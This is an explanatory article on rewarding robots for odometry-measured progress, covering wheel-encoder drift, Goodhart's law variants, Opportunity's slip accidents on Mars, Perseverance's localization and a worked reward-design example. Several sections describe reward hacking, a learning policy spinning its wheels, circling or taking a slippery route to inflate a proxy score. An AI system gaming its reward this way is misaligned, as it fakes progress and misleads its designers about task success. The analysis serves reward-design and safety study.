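# Rewarding a robot for odometry-measured progress when the goal is a physical location

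## Odometry, rewards and the gap between measured and real progress

Odometry estimates a robot's movement from onboard measurements. The most common form counts wheel turns, as a car's odometer does. Other forms use the motion of leg joints, inertial sensors, or the way a scene shifts between camera images (visual odometry). Adding up the measured motion gives an estimate of the robot's pose, meaning its position and heading, relative to its starting point.

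Designers often want a robot to reach a particular place, such as a charging dock, but train or score it on its measured progress because arrival is rare early in training and wheel counts are easy to collect and always available. Measured progress mostly matches real progress, but if a wheel spins on loose sand, for example, the count rises while the robot stays put. When the count is used only to plot the robot's position on a map, this error just puts the robot in the wrong spot on the map, but a learning algorithm rewarded for a high count may learn to spin the wheels.

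### From encoder counts to a pose

A wheel encoder is a sensor that emits a fixed number of pulses for each turn of a wheel or motor shaft. Borenstein and Feng (1996), in *Measurement and Correction of Systematic Odometry Errors in Mobile Robots*, describe the calculation for a differential-drive robot, which has two separately driven wheels on one axle and steers by turning them at different speeds. The circumference of the wheel, divided by the number of pulses per turn, gives the distance that one pulse stands for. Multiplying by the pulses counted in a short interval gives a distance L for the left wheel and R for the right. Two formulas turn these into the motion of the robot's centre:

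distance forward = (L + R) / 2

change of heading = (R − L) / b

Here b is the wheelbase, the distance between the points where the two wheels touch the floor, and the change of heading is in radians. The software moves the estimated position forward along the current heading, updates the heading, and repeats this for the next batch of pulses.

Mandve and Kant (2026) ran the experiments in *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* on a small robot with wheels 7 cm across, a wheelbase of 14.7 cm and 1,440 pulses per wheel turn. Each pulse therefore represents about 0.15 mm of wheel travel. A full turn of both wheels moves the estimated position 22 cm straight ahead, while a full turn of the right wheel alone moves it 11 cm and changes the estimated heading by about 86 degrees.

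Each update starts from the previous pose estimate, so an error at the third metre is still in the estimate at the three-hundredth. The growth of the total error over time or distance is called drift. Odometry alone cannot reveal drift, because the encoders can send the same pulses whether a wheel grips or slips. Mandve and Kant write the heading error as the integral over time of the turning rate implied by the wheels minus the body's actual turning rate. The encoders supply only the first rate, so when odometry shows a robot back at its starting point, it cannot confirm that the robot is there.

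An odometry estimate can include a forecast of its likely drift. *TACO* (2026) describes a navigation method that carries a position estimate forward between external fixes. It forecasts the sideways error by multiplying the distance travelled, the noise of the gyroscope (which measures turning rate) and the square root of the time since the last fix, then tripling the result as a safety margin so that the system asks for a new fix early. With a gyroscope noise of 0.001 radians per square-root second, travelling 100 m in 100 seconds gives a forecast of 3 m. Because the forecast depends only on distance, time and gyroscope noise, it would be 3 m whether the robot had strayed by 10 cm or 10 m.

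### How small errors grow

Heading errors do the most damage. *Mobile Robot Positioning* (Borenstein, Everett and colleagues, 1997), a survey of the field, points out that even a small, momentary heading error produces a sideways position error that keeps growing as the robot drives.

Suppose the goal lies 100 m straight ahead, and the robot's real heading is a constant 1 degree to the left of its estimated heading. When odometry shows 100 m, the estimated position is exactly at the goal, but the robot is 100 × sin 1°, or about 1.75 m, to the left of it. The robot has missed the goal even though the measured distance is almost perfect, with a shortfall of only 1.5 cm along the intended line.

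If the heading error instead starts at zero and grows by 0.1 degree per metre, it reaches 10 degrees at the end of the trip and averages 5 degrees, and the robot finishes about 8.7 m off the line. The sideways error is roughly half the rate of growth (in radians per metre) times the square of the distance, so doubling the length of the trip roughly quadruples it, whereas the sideways error from a constant heading error only doubles. On a robot with the dimensions given above, a 0.02 mm difference between the wheel diameters is enough to cause this drift.

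Measured drift varies a lot with the vehicle and the ground. Le Gentil, Lisus and Barfoot (2025), in *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?*, combined a wheel encoder with a gyroscope on a car and drove loops around a campus in Toronto. On good roads, the position error averaged 0.18 percent of the distance driven. In a snowstorm, with the driver pulling the handbrake in sharp turns to make the car skid, it averaged 1.03 percent and reached 1.95 percent in the worst of the five skidding runs. Borenstein and colleagues report that an indoor robot without a gyroscope had an average error of 330 mm, about 2 percent, after a square course of 16 m. Careful calibration cut that error to 24 mm. The car results show that wheel odometry can be very accurate, at least when nobody is rewarding the vehicle for a high wheel count.

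### Where the errors come from, and what corrects them

An incorrect wheel radius scales every measured distance by the same factor. If wear has reduced the radius by 1 percent and the software still uses the old figure, 100 m of road registers as 101 m. This error is steady, and Borenstein and Feng consider it easy to remove with an ordinary tape measure. Heading bias is harder to find. It comes from wheels of unequal size, from uncertainty about the wheelbase (rubber tyres touch the floor over an area rather than at a point), or from a gyroscope that registers a slight turn when there is none. Le Gentil and colleagues estimated the gyroscope's bias by averaging its output over two seconds while the encoder showed no motion. This method assumes that the car is still whenever its wheels are, which is false when it skids with locked wheels.

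Slip is the share of wheel motion that does not move the robot over the ground. At 30 percent slip, 10 m of wheel travel carries the robot 7 m. A robot blocked by a wall while its wheels keep turning has 100 percent slip. Borenstein and Feng name oil spills, hard acceleration, fast turning and contact with outside objects among the causes. Le Gentil and colleagues call the resulting error "unrecoverable" because later wheel data cannot correct it. A spinning wheel registers too much motion and can inflate a score for distance, whereas a locked wheel on a sliding car registers too little.

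Some of these causes depend on how the robot drives. A worn tyre gives the same percentage error whatever the controller commands, but the error from acceleration depends on how hard the robot accelerates. Error that varies with the robot's behaviour is called action-dependent error. Mandve and Kant measured a clear case in 539 usable trials of five fixed emergency manoeuvres at three approach speeds, comparing heading measurements from the encoders and an overhead camera. In one manoeuvre, a spin with the wheels turning in opposite directions, the average encoder error rose from 3.8 degrees at a commanded 45 cm/s to 8.9 degrees at 65 cm/s. A variant of the spin showed a similar rise. In a wide arc and in a pivot around one braked wheel, the error changed by less than 0.4 degrees over the same range. The gyroscope's error in the spins stayed near 3 degrees at every speed.

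The trials used one robot on one tiled floor, and the robot was not learning anything. But they show that an ordinary choice, how fast to enter a spin, can more than double one sensor's error while barely affecting another sensor on the same robot.

Correcting drift takes information from outside the chain of wheel counts. Several kinds of reference supply it:

- Beacons are transmitters at surveyed points, from which the robot works out its position by distances or angles. They are reliable, and costly to install.
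- Satellite positioning works outdoors. In 1996 Borenstein and Feng put its accuracy at 10 to 30 m. The best receivers are now so much better that Le Gentil and colleagues used one, combined with inertial sensors, as the standard against which they judged their odometry.
- Map matching compares what the robot's sensors pick up with a stored map, and so needs a map and recognisable surroundings.
- Motion capture uses fixed cameras that track markers on the robot's body. It suits a laboratory. The overhead camera of Mandve and Kant is a modest relative of it, with an average position error of 0.3 cm when they checked it at two surveyed marks.

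Engineers usually combine odometry with an outside reference in a state estimator, often a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next pose from the motion data, then shifts that prediction toward each new position reading, moving it further when the reading is more reliable. In a real-robot test reported in *Mobile Robot Localization via Indoor Positioning System and Odometry Fusion* (2025), the wheel-only path ended well away from the true finishing point, and adding noisy readings from an indoor positioning system reduced the error to 1.1 m. Experimenters need the robot's actual pose, called ground truth, to measure the error in any such estimate. A simulator provides it exactly, and outside equipment can measure it closely in a laboratory.

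### Paying a robot for distance

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program selects an action using its policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in the current situation. A formula written by the designer then returns a number, the reward. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of its value, two steps later for γ², and so on. Training changes the policy to raise the average return. The designer's purpose affects training only through the reward formula. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward is often better regarded as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition, because it is impractical to write a formula that completely captures a complex real-world task.

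When a robot's goal is to physically reach a place, the obvious reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. But an untrained policy acts more or less at random, so the robot may never enter the right room. Every attempt then receives zero reward, and the algorithm has no basis for ranking the attempts. Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019), in *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, describe this difficulty in simulated houses, where a policy must leave a room, pass through doors and follow hallways before it achieves much. They eased it partly by having the policy first imitate 693 recorded human trajectories. The more common remedy is a dense reward, which gives feedback at nearly every step, and distance is the natural quantity to reward.

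"Rewarding progress" can refer to two different formulas. A distance-to-goal reward is the reduction in the robot's distance from the goal at each step. A distance-travelled reward is based on speed or path length, regardless of destination. The two are equal while the robot drives straight toward the goal. If it drives 5 m forward and 5 m back, the distance-to-goal reward totals zero (ignoring discounting), while the distance-travelled reward totals 10.

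Both need a position or a speed at every step. A simulator provides the exact position, and motion capture can provide it in a laboratory. A robot learning in a warehouse or a private house often has only its own sensors. Chen and colleagues computed their reward entirely from on-board sensors because, they said, this made it suitable for real-world use. They also noted that wheel slip can make the estimated position differ from the true one. The test that decides whether the robot has arrived may use the same estimate. In the example of the constant 1-degree error, a test that accepted any estimated distance under half a metre would record a success with the robot 1.75 m from the goal.

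Measured progress can differ from real progress because of three distinct faults, and fixing one does little for the others. First, the measurement can be wrong even with no optimiser involved, as when a robot follows its instructions, drifts, and ends up in the wrong place. Second, the measurement can be accurate but track the wrong quantity. If a designer wants the robot at the door but rewards distance travelled, the robot earns reward for circling the room even with perfect sensors. Third, the measurement error can depend on the robot's actions, and the learner raises its score by increasing that error. Better calibration addresses the first fault but doesn't stop the circling. Basing the reward on distance to the goal removes the reward for circling, but wheel spin in the direction of the goal still registers as an approach.

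Driving in circles or spinning the wheels to collect reward is reward hacking in the loose sense of raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective (formal definitions are stricter). Odometry drift alone is not reward hacking, because it is not a response to the reward.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These cases fit a general observation that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he said that a pattern seen in past statistics is likely to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes". The usual modern paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

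Robot calibration provides an example that involves no learning algorithm. A traditional test of odometry sends the robot round a 4 m square and compares its actual finishing position with the computed one. Borenstein and Feng consider a robot whose unequal wheels bend each side of the square, which should be straight, by 3 degrees. To improve the test result, the experimenter adjusts the wheelbase figure in the software until the robot returns to its starting point. The robot now turns 93 degrees at each corner, which cancels the bend, so the result looks excellent even though the robot has two errors instead of one. In the opposite direction, the errors would add up to 6 degrees for each side and corner, or 24 degrees in all. Their remedy was to run the test in both directions, so that errors that cancel in one direction are exposed in the other.

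*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can break its relation to a goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise, so choosing a high M also tends to choose high noise. Suppose a robot's real distances vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the odometry error varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, both normally distributed. A run that measures 3 m above average is then, on average, only 2.4 m above it. The run with the highest measurement is still the best one to pick. This mild effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but its size depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect for normally distributed errors. However, if extreme errors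 are common enough, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the highest values of M go with lower values of G. Wheel odometry might have such errors on bad ground, where most runs have small errors but a stuck robot with its motors running can log many metres.

Extremal Goodhart concerns measures that track the goal only within a certain range. For example, an engineer might check encoder distance against a tape measure at low speed, find good agreement, and then select the controller with the highest encoder distance per minute. The selected controller runs so fast that the tyres lose their grip, and encoder distance no longer matches the distance travelled. In a simple model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the goal equals the measure plus one constant below some threshold and plus a different constant above it. The fast spins described earlier fit the general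 pattern, but the three speeds tested are too few to show where a threshold would lie, or whether there is one.

In causal Goodhart, intervening on a measure breaks its link to the goal. On ordinary drives, the robot covers more ground when its wheels turn more. If an operator lifts the drive wheels off the floor and runs the motors, the wheel count rises but the robot goes nowhere. Selecting the ordinary drives with the highest counts would not cause this problem, because on those drives the robot moved as its wheels turned.

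Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the rewarded agent finds a cause of the measure that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure, and changes that cause to raise the measure. In odometry, the neglected cause is slip. The designer saw hardly any slip when testing the robot with a careful driver, but a policy rewarded for wheel distance can produce as much slip as the floor allows.

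It is debatable whether to call such a policy "adversarial". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and judged the models in its own experiments too weak to do that. Wheel-spinning requires less sophistication, since a robot can learn it by trial and error without any model of what the designer wanted. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The odometry case partly supports this objection. A learner that spins its wheels is responding to an incentive, is manipulating the count directly, and may well be running the wheels at speeds nobody calibrated, so it could fit three of the four categories at once. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the categories often overlap in practice.

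## The Mars rover Opportunity: wheels that turned while the rover stood still

NASA's six-wheeled rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, three weeks after its twin, Spirit. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent each rover a list of commands about once per sol (a Martian day, some 40 minutes longer than Earth's). The rover then drove with nobody steering, because a radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to make the round trip. The driving software did not learn from rewards, so Opportunity's accidents show the harm that a wrong distance measurement can cause even without reward learning.

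*Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Maimone, Cheng and Matthies) describes how the software estimated the rover's pose. Eight times a second, it took heading and tilt from gyroscopes and accelerometers, and distance from the wheel encoders. The design goal was an error of at most 10 percent over a 100 m drive. The inertial sensors usually drifted by less than 3 degrees per hour, so heading, usually the weak point of odometry, was more reliable than distance. The accuracy of the distance estimate depended on how well the wheels gripped the ground. On firm, level ground it was very accurate. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) reports that Spirit accumulated a position error of only 3 percent over 2 km.

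### Half the way up a crater wall

Opportunity had landed inside a small crater with sandy walls, and it first tried to drive up one of them on 8 February 2004. SpaceNews reported how the rover's mobility lead, Randy Lindemann, explained the result. One turn of a wheel corresponds to 80 cm of travel, so after four turns the software registered 320 cm and the drive ended as a success. But half of the turning was slip, which the wheel data did not show, and the rover had climbed only about 160 cm.

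The drivers first compensated for slip by adjusting their commands, without changing how the rover measured distance. While Opportunity was travelling to Mars, engineers had driven a test rover on a tilting platform of dry sand and plotted its slip against the slope. Down a 15-degree slope, it slid an extra 25 cm for every metre commanded. Up a 20-degree slope, it gained only 10 cm per metre, so climbing 1 m required a command of about 10 m. The chart worked surprisingly well on Martian sand. In mid-February, a 15 m drive planned with it ended within half a metre of the target, although the rover slipped by 10 to 17 percent on the way. Without the correction, it could have missed by 2.6 m.

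Such a calibration chart holds only where the ground behaves like the test sand. Maimone and colleagues note that it had no values for bare bedrock or for mixtures of rock and loose sand. Spirit once reached 100 percent slip on a 16-degree slope, then only 20 percent on a 19-degree slope a few metres away, and Biesiadecki and colleagues could see no difference between the two surfaces. When Opportunity first tried to leave its landing crater, in March 2004, it had 100 percent slip over a whole 12.5 m segment, according to Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005), in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*. It got out the next day by driving diagonally across the slope.

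### Fifty metres of wheel travel in one ripple

A year later Opportunity was crossing an open plain with many low sand ripples and almost no rocks. The drivers made long "blind" drives, in which the rover follows a fixed path without taking images to check the terrain or its own progress. Steve Squyres, who led the mission's science team, said in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that blind driving was fast and had seemed appropriate because the rover had safely crossed so many other dunes.

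On 26 April 2005, Opportunity was supposed to drive 90 m in reverse. JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights* records that the rover had covered nearly 40 m when its wheels began to slip in a ripple about a third of a metre high and 2.5 m wide. The wheels kept turning enough to have covered the remaining distance, about 50 m. Maimone and colleagues give the same figure and add that the churned tracks near the rover were only 2 m long. At the normal speed of a blind drive, 50 m takes about 25 minutes. By the end, the wheels had turned enough for a 90 m drive, but the rover was less than half that distance from its starting point.

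When the rover tried to turn at the end of the drive, the software detected that it had not turned properly and stopped all motion. The rover measured its heading with inertial sensors, which do not depend on wheel grip, so this was probably the first measurement of the drive that could show that the wheel odometry was wrong. The other automatic checks available, including those on tilt, suspension angles and motor current, did not measure movement over the ground. The hazard-avoidance software was not running, and it would have been little help because it recognised only shapes such as rocks, steps and holes, and would have classified soft sand without such shapes as safe.

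A blind drive command makes the rover turn its wheels until the wheel count reaches the planned distance. On sand, the count can reach that distance wherever the rover actually is. Here, the length of the plan determined how long the wheels dug. They would have dug for about 20 m of wheel travel under a 60 m plan and about 80 m under a 120 m plan, unless something else had intervened. This happened without an optimiser, because the drivers had tied the end of the drive to a count that kept rising after the rover had stopped moving.

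The wheels had sunk more than 10 cm into what the team later called Purgatory Dune. After more than a week of tests in simulated Martian sand on Earth, the drivers commanded a first move of about two and a half wheel turns. The rover advanced 2.8 cm, as *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* reports. JPL's *Slow Progress in Dune (Left Rear Wheel)* (2005) reports 46 m of wheel travel and 26 cm of movement over the first eight drives, or 99.4 percent slip. By the time the rover had moved one metre, its wheels had turned through 192 m, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars*. The rover reached firm ground on 4 June, more than five weeks after getting stuck.

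### Checking the wheels against the cameras

Opportunity already had a way to measure its real movement. Visual odometry was on board from the start as an optional extra, and the drivers had relied on it for months on steep crater slopes. Spirit's drivers had even begun using it to detect slip in late 2004, after a potato-sized rock jammed one of that rover's wheels. Opportunity's drivers seldom used it on the plains, where it was slow and seemed unnecessary. After Purgatory they made it a condition of driving over sand. A slip check goes as follows:

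1. The rover photographs the ground with a pair of cameras on its mast. The software picks out distinctive points and uses the difference between the two images to work out where each point lies in three dimensions.
2. The rover drives a short step, commonly 20 cm for a slip check, and takes a second pair of images.
3. The software finds the same points again and calculates which movement of the rover best explains their new positions, throwing out points that disagree with the rest.
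4. It compares this movement with the distance commanded. Slip is 1 − (measured distance / commanded distance).
5. If slip exceeds a limit set by the drivers, the rover skips its remaining drive commands and waits for instructions.

Mars Daily reports that on a drive in June 2005, Opportunity was to make two moves of 25 cm each, with a slip limit of 30 percent. Visual odometry measured 17.1 cm for the first move, so slip was 1 − 17.1/25, or about 32 percent. This was above the limit, and the rover did not make the second move.

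On longer drives over sand, the new rule allowed at most 5 m of blind driving before each check. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) describes a drive that October in which the rover was to go 35 m blind, with a check every 5 m, then 10 m on a path it chose itself. The drive would stop if slip exceeded 40 percent. Slip was 44.5 percent at the first check, and the drive ended with the front wheels 4 to 5 cm deep in the sand. Two sols later the drivers backed the rover 5.3 m onto rock, with slip of 3 to 12 percent. Without the checks, the wheels could have kept turning for the remaining 30 m of blind driving.

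If that check used the usual 20 cm step, the rover moved about 11.1 cm and would have passed at 12 cm. The method can resolve a difference that small. For the first eight escape drives from Purgatory, Maimone and colleagues compared the on-board results with separate calculations from sharper images taken before and after each day's drive. The on-board daily distances totaled 28 cm and the sharper images gave 26.5 cm, while the wheels had logged 46 m. The average error per update was at most 2 mm, or one percentage point of slip on a 20 cm step.

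Visual odometry also fails, but for different reasons. It needs visible texture, and smooth sand has little. At Purgatory the drivers solved this by pointing the cameras at the rover's own tracks. In the mission's first two years, the software failed to produce an answer on 47 of Opportunity's 875 attempts. After a failed update, the rover keeps its wheel-based estimate, so drivers must also tell it what to do in that case. Otherwise it continues the drive using the measurement they wanted to check.

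Wrong answers from visual odometry are rarer. On one drive in 2004, the cameras were aimed at two small rocks, and the software tracked more points on the rover's shadow, which moves with the rover, than on the rocks. It therefore computed the wrong position, even though the rover had made progress. Errors can also stop a drive that is going well. *Opportunity Sol 521 (Spirit Sol 542)* (2010), a rover driver's diary, describes a 16 m drive in July 2005 that covered only about 10 m because visual odometry gave a couple of wrong results during slip checks. Losing 6 m was minor compared with spending five weeks in a dune, but the rover lost that distance on passable ground.

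Setting the slip limit involves a similar compromise. On Spirit's hills, Biesiadecki and colleagues found that a 40 percent limit stopped too many drives, and they raised it so that the rover halted only when it was making almost no progress. Opportunity's drivers kept the limit at 40 percent on the plains in October 2005. Normal slip there was low (the drive two sols earlier had peaked at 2.5 percent), so a reading of 44.5 percent was a clear warning.

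### The price in speed

Opportunity's processor ran at 20 MHz, and one cycle of visual odometry, from taking the images to updating the position, took about three minutes. Using visual odometry cut the rover's speed from about 120 m per hour to about 10. The table uses the top speeds that Biesiadecki and colleagues list for each way of driving. The last column shows how long a 90 m drive, the distance planned on the day of the Purgatory accident, would take at each speed.

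| Way of driving | Top speed | Time for 90 m |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 124 m/h | 44 minutes |
| Hazard avoidance | 36 m/h | 2.5 hours |
| Visual odometry at every step | 10 m/h | 9 hours |
| Hazard avoidance and visual odometry | 6 m/h | 15 hours |

Power and temperature typically limited driving to 1.5 to 2 hours per sol. With visual odometry at every step, a 90 m drive would have taken most of a week. Checking only every 5 m, at three minutes per check, would add a little under an hour to the 44 minutes of blind driving, so the whole drive could still fit into one sol. The drivers accepted that the wheels could turn through up to 5 m of travel before a check showed how far the rover had actually moved.

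### Stuck again, between checks

On 28 May 2006 Opportunity dug itself into another ripple, although slip checks had been in use for a year. A few days earlier, the drivers had parked it on a slight incline to tilt its solar panels toward the Sun. They now planned to drive it about 30 m along the trough between two ripples, after first turning it on the spot to line it up. The project manager, John Callas, explained that the rover was turning more or less on top of a ripple and that no slip checks were running (Rayl, 2006, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*).

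The drivers normally checked for slip at risky moments such as crossing a crest. They had stopped checking in the troughs because checks took time and the troughs had always been safe. The manoeuvres on the crest were part of a trough drive, so the drivers did not check for slip during them. A check later in the sequence detected extreme slip and ended the drive after about 1.5 m of progress. By then the rear wheels, which were leading because the rover was driving backwards, had dug in about halfway, while the front wheels had barely sunk.

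An intermittent check can detect slip only when it runs, after any earlier digging has already happened. If checks are scheduled by distance, turns on the spot also don't bring the next check closer, because they work the wheels into the sand without adding forward distance. Even so, the late check made a large difference. SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Opportunity Status 1 June 2006* (2006) reports that the first escape drive gained 9 cm from 5 m of commanded motion, more than three times the rate at Purgatory.

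SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Opportunity Status 9 June 2006* (2006) reports that the next four drives moved the rover 8, 4.2, 5 and 28 cm, though each was commanded to cover 10 m. The rover broke free on the sixth drive. The drivers had commanded ten steps of 1 m, and the software stopped after three because visual odometry had measured 2.8 m of progress. If the drive had ended on wheel travel alone, as at Purgatory, the rover would have continued for another 7 m after reaching firm rock. Getting out took eight sols, compared with 39 the year before.

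### How Perseverance corrects its position

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, largely avoids the trade-off between speed and measurement because it can run visual odometry and hazard avoidance while driving at close to its motors' top speed, according to *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Running visual odometry continuously removes the gaps in which Opportunity got stuck, but the position estimate still drifts and can be off by as much as 35 m on long drives, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The rover may then end its drive early because the software cannot rule out that it is near dangerous ground.

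Mars has no satellite positioning to correct this drift. Until 2026, mapping specialists on Earth corrected it by comparing a panorama from the rover with pictures taken from orbit, which could take a day or more. A new system, Mars Global Localization, makes the comparison on the rover. The rover first takes a sighting of the Sun to correct its heading, which leaves only its position to find. It then photographs its surroundings in five overlapping pairs of images. The software turns these into an overhead view with ground heights, then searches a stored orbital map within 30 m of the estimated position for the place that best matches the view. The distance between that place and the estimate is the correction.

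The matching runs on a phone-type processor that Perseverance carried for communicating with a small helicopter. The processor is far faster than the rover's main computer, but it has no protection against radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. The main computer therefore accepts a position only if two separate runs agree to within 10 cm, and it also sets limits on the confidence of the match and the size of the correction. Nash and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.36 m on images from 264 earlier stops, with 99 percent of results within 0.93 m of the positions human specialists had worked out.

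The rover first used the system in normal operations on 2 February 2026, after driving itself 159 m. One run failed because of a corrupted image, and the next two gave identical answers. The correction was 1.27 m, less than 1 percent of the drive. The radius of uncertainty, a forecast of possible drift, shrank from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. The original radius was more than six times the actual error, so most of the benefit was learning that the old position estimate had been fairly good. A second use on 16 February, after a 36 m drive, corrected the position estimate by 35 cm.

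The team plans to run the matching once per sol, after driving ends, to remove the drift that has built up. During the drive, visual odometry remains the protection against a repeat of Purgatory. Drivers on Earth don't need to trust the wheel count for either task.

Throughout these episodes, the rover's operators wanted less slip. They steered for rock, kept to the troughs and tightened the checks after each accident, and the rover's software was not rewarded for turning the wheels more. A policy trained to maximize wheel turns would have the opposite incentive, and might come to prefer slippery ground. Opportunity's record cannot show how easily a policy would learn to do this, or whether a check every 5 m would still work on a policy that had.

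## A worked example: when turning the wheels pays better than arriving

Opportunity's wheels kept digging because the drivers had set the drive to end at a certain count of wheel turns. If a designer bases a learning robot's reward on the same count, errors in the count can also affect which route the robot learns to take. A simple way to test a reward formula is to add up the reward it would give for each of two possible runs, one clearly better than the other. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to published reward formulas for self-driving cars, comparing a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine formulas that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher total.

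### What the rewards add up to

Write e(t) for the estimated distance to the goal after step t, so that a distance-to-goal reward pays e(t−1) − e(t) for that step. Over a run of T steps, without discounting, the rewards add up to

[e(0) − e(1)] + [e(1) − e(2)] + … + [e(T−1) − e(T)] = e(0) − e(T)

Every estimate between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, leaving the estimated starting distance minus the final estimated distance, e(T). The same formula applied to the robot's actual positions gives the actual starting distance minus the final actual distance, d(T). If the software has the correct starting position, the proxy return exceeds the true return by d(T) − e(T).

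The triangle inequality limits this difference to the final position error, which is the distance between the robot's actual and estimated final positions. If those positions are 2 m apart, their distances from the goal differ by at most 2 m, so the proxy return is wrong by at most 2 m. The error in the return is often much smaller. For a robot 50 m short of the goal, a sideways position error of 1 m changes the distance to the goal by only about 1 cm.

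*Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (Datta, Maksymets and colleagues, 2020) measures distance along the shortest walkable path, so this limit becomes the walking distance between the actual and estimated positions. Indoors, a 30 cm error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of a wall could change the reward by several metres.

The rewards also can't total more than the starting distance, because the estimated distance to the goal can't fall below zero. If the wheels keep spinning after the estimated position reaches the goal, that position moves past the goal and the total falls. A reward for distance travelled has no such limit, so a robot with its wheels in the air could collect it until the battery ran out.

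With discounting, the estimates in the middle of the run no longer cancel completely. Potential-based shaping, a small change to the formula, restores the cancellation. The examples below leave discounting out.

### Ten metres of sand or twelve of firm ground

The following example is constructed, with round numbers. A robot starts 10 m from its goal. It earns 1 for each metre by which its estimated distance to the goal falls, and pays 0.1 for each metre of wheel travel. Odometry supplies the estimate, and two routes are available:

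- A detour over firm ground is 12 m long. The wheels grip, the odometry is correct and the robot arrives.
- The straight route crosses sand. The wheels turn through 10 m, but the robot moves only 1 m and stops 9 m short. This is 90 percent slip, less than Opportunity had at Purgatory.

On the detour, the proxy return and the true return are both 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. On the sand, the estimated distance also falls from 10 m to zero, and the wheel penalty is only 1.0, so the proxy return is 9.0. The robot actually gets only 1 m closer to the goal, so the true return is 1 − 1.0 = 0. The proxy exceeds the true return by 9, which is exactly the final position error in metres.

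Slip doesn't affect the 9.0, so the robot would earn the same on the sand if it moved 5 m or didn't move at all. The sand scores higher because it takes 2 m less wheel travel, worth 0.2, and the reward formula has no penalty for the missing 9 m.

Designers commonly add a bonus for arrival, say 5. Its effect depends on the success check, the test that decides whether the robot has arrived.

| Reward | Firm detour | Sand |
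|---|---|---|
| True return, no bonus | 8.8 | 0 |
| Proxy return, no bonus | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Proxy return, bonus when odometry shows arrival | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Proxy return, bonus when a beacon at the goal detects the robot | 13.8 | 9.0 |

If the success check uses odometry, both routes collect the bonus, so the sand route still scores 0.2 more, even with a bonus of 500. If the check uses a physical beacon, only the detour collects the bonus, and it scores 4.8 more than the sand route even though the distance reward is still based on wheel travel. Any bonus above 0.2 is enough, because it only has to outweigh the difference in wheel travel. With a 40 m detour, the extra 30 m of wheel travel lowers the reward by 3, so the bonus must exceed 3. If drift makes the robot miss the beacon on half of its 12 m detours, the average bonus is halved and the threshold doubles to 0.4.

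These thresholds show which route scores higher, but the robot can compare the routes only after trying both. If it finds the sand first and earns 9.0 every time, it may rarely explore far enough along the detour to discover the bonus.

The low threshold also depends on there being a firm route. Suppose every route is straight across sand with 20 percent slip. The wheels must turn through 12.5 m to cover the 10 m, so when the robot reaches the beacon, odometry places it 2.5 m beyond the goal. The distance reward falls to 7.5 and the wheel cost is 1.25, which leaves 6.25 plus the bonus. Stopping 2 m short, when odometry shows arrival, earns 9.0, so the bonus must exceed 2.75 for reaching the beacon to earn more. At 90 percent slip it would have to exceed 99, because the distance reward penalises every metre of overshoot in the robot's estimate.

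Only the last position estimate affects the total reward, because the earlier ones cancel in the sum, so one accurate position at the end of the run corrects the total. If the beacon also resets the position estimate on arrival, the threshold at 20 percent slip drops from 2.75 to 0.25. If someone measures the robot's final position after every run, including the failures, and the last reward uses that measurement, the original example needs no bonus. The sand then earns 0 and the detour earns 8.8. This takes only one outside measurement per run, but the rewards during the run are still misleading, and the correction comes as one large penalty at the end, which may slow learning.

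### Noise that averages out

The sand biases the odometry in the same direction every time. Random error has a much weaker effect. Suppose a robot moves along a straight track in 10 cm steps, with a random odometry error of about 1 cm per step. If the error averages zero and does not depend on what the robot does, the typical error in the total after 100 steps is about 10 cm. Some runs score too high and others too low, but the average return is correct as long as the formula counts an overshoot as a negative distance.

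*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that makes actions more probable when high returns follow them. The algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction to change the policy to raise its average return. If each reward carries independent noise with a mean of zero, unrelated to the states and actions so far, the gradient estimate is still correct on average, only more variable. The bound on this extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

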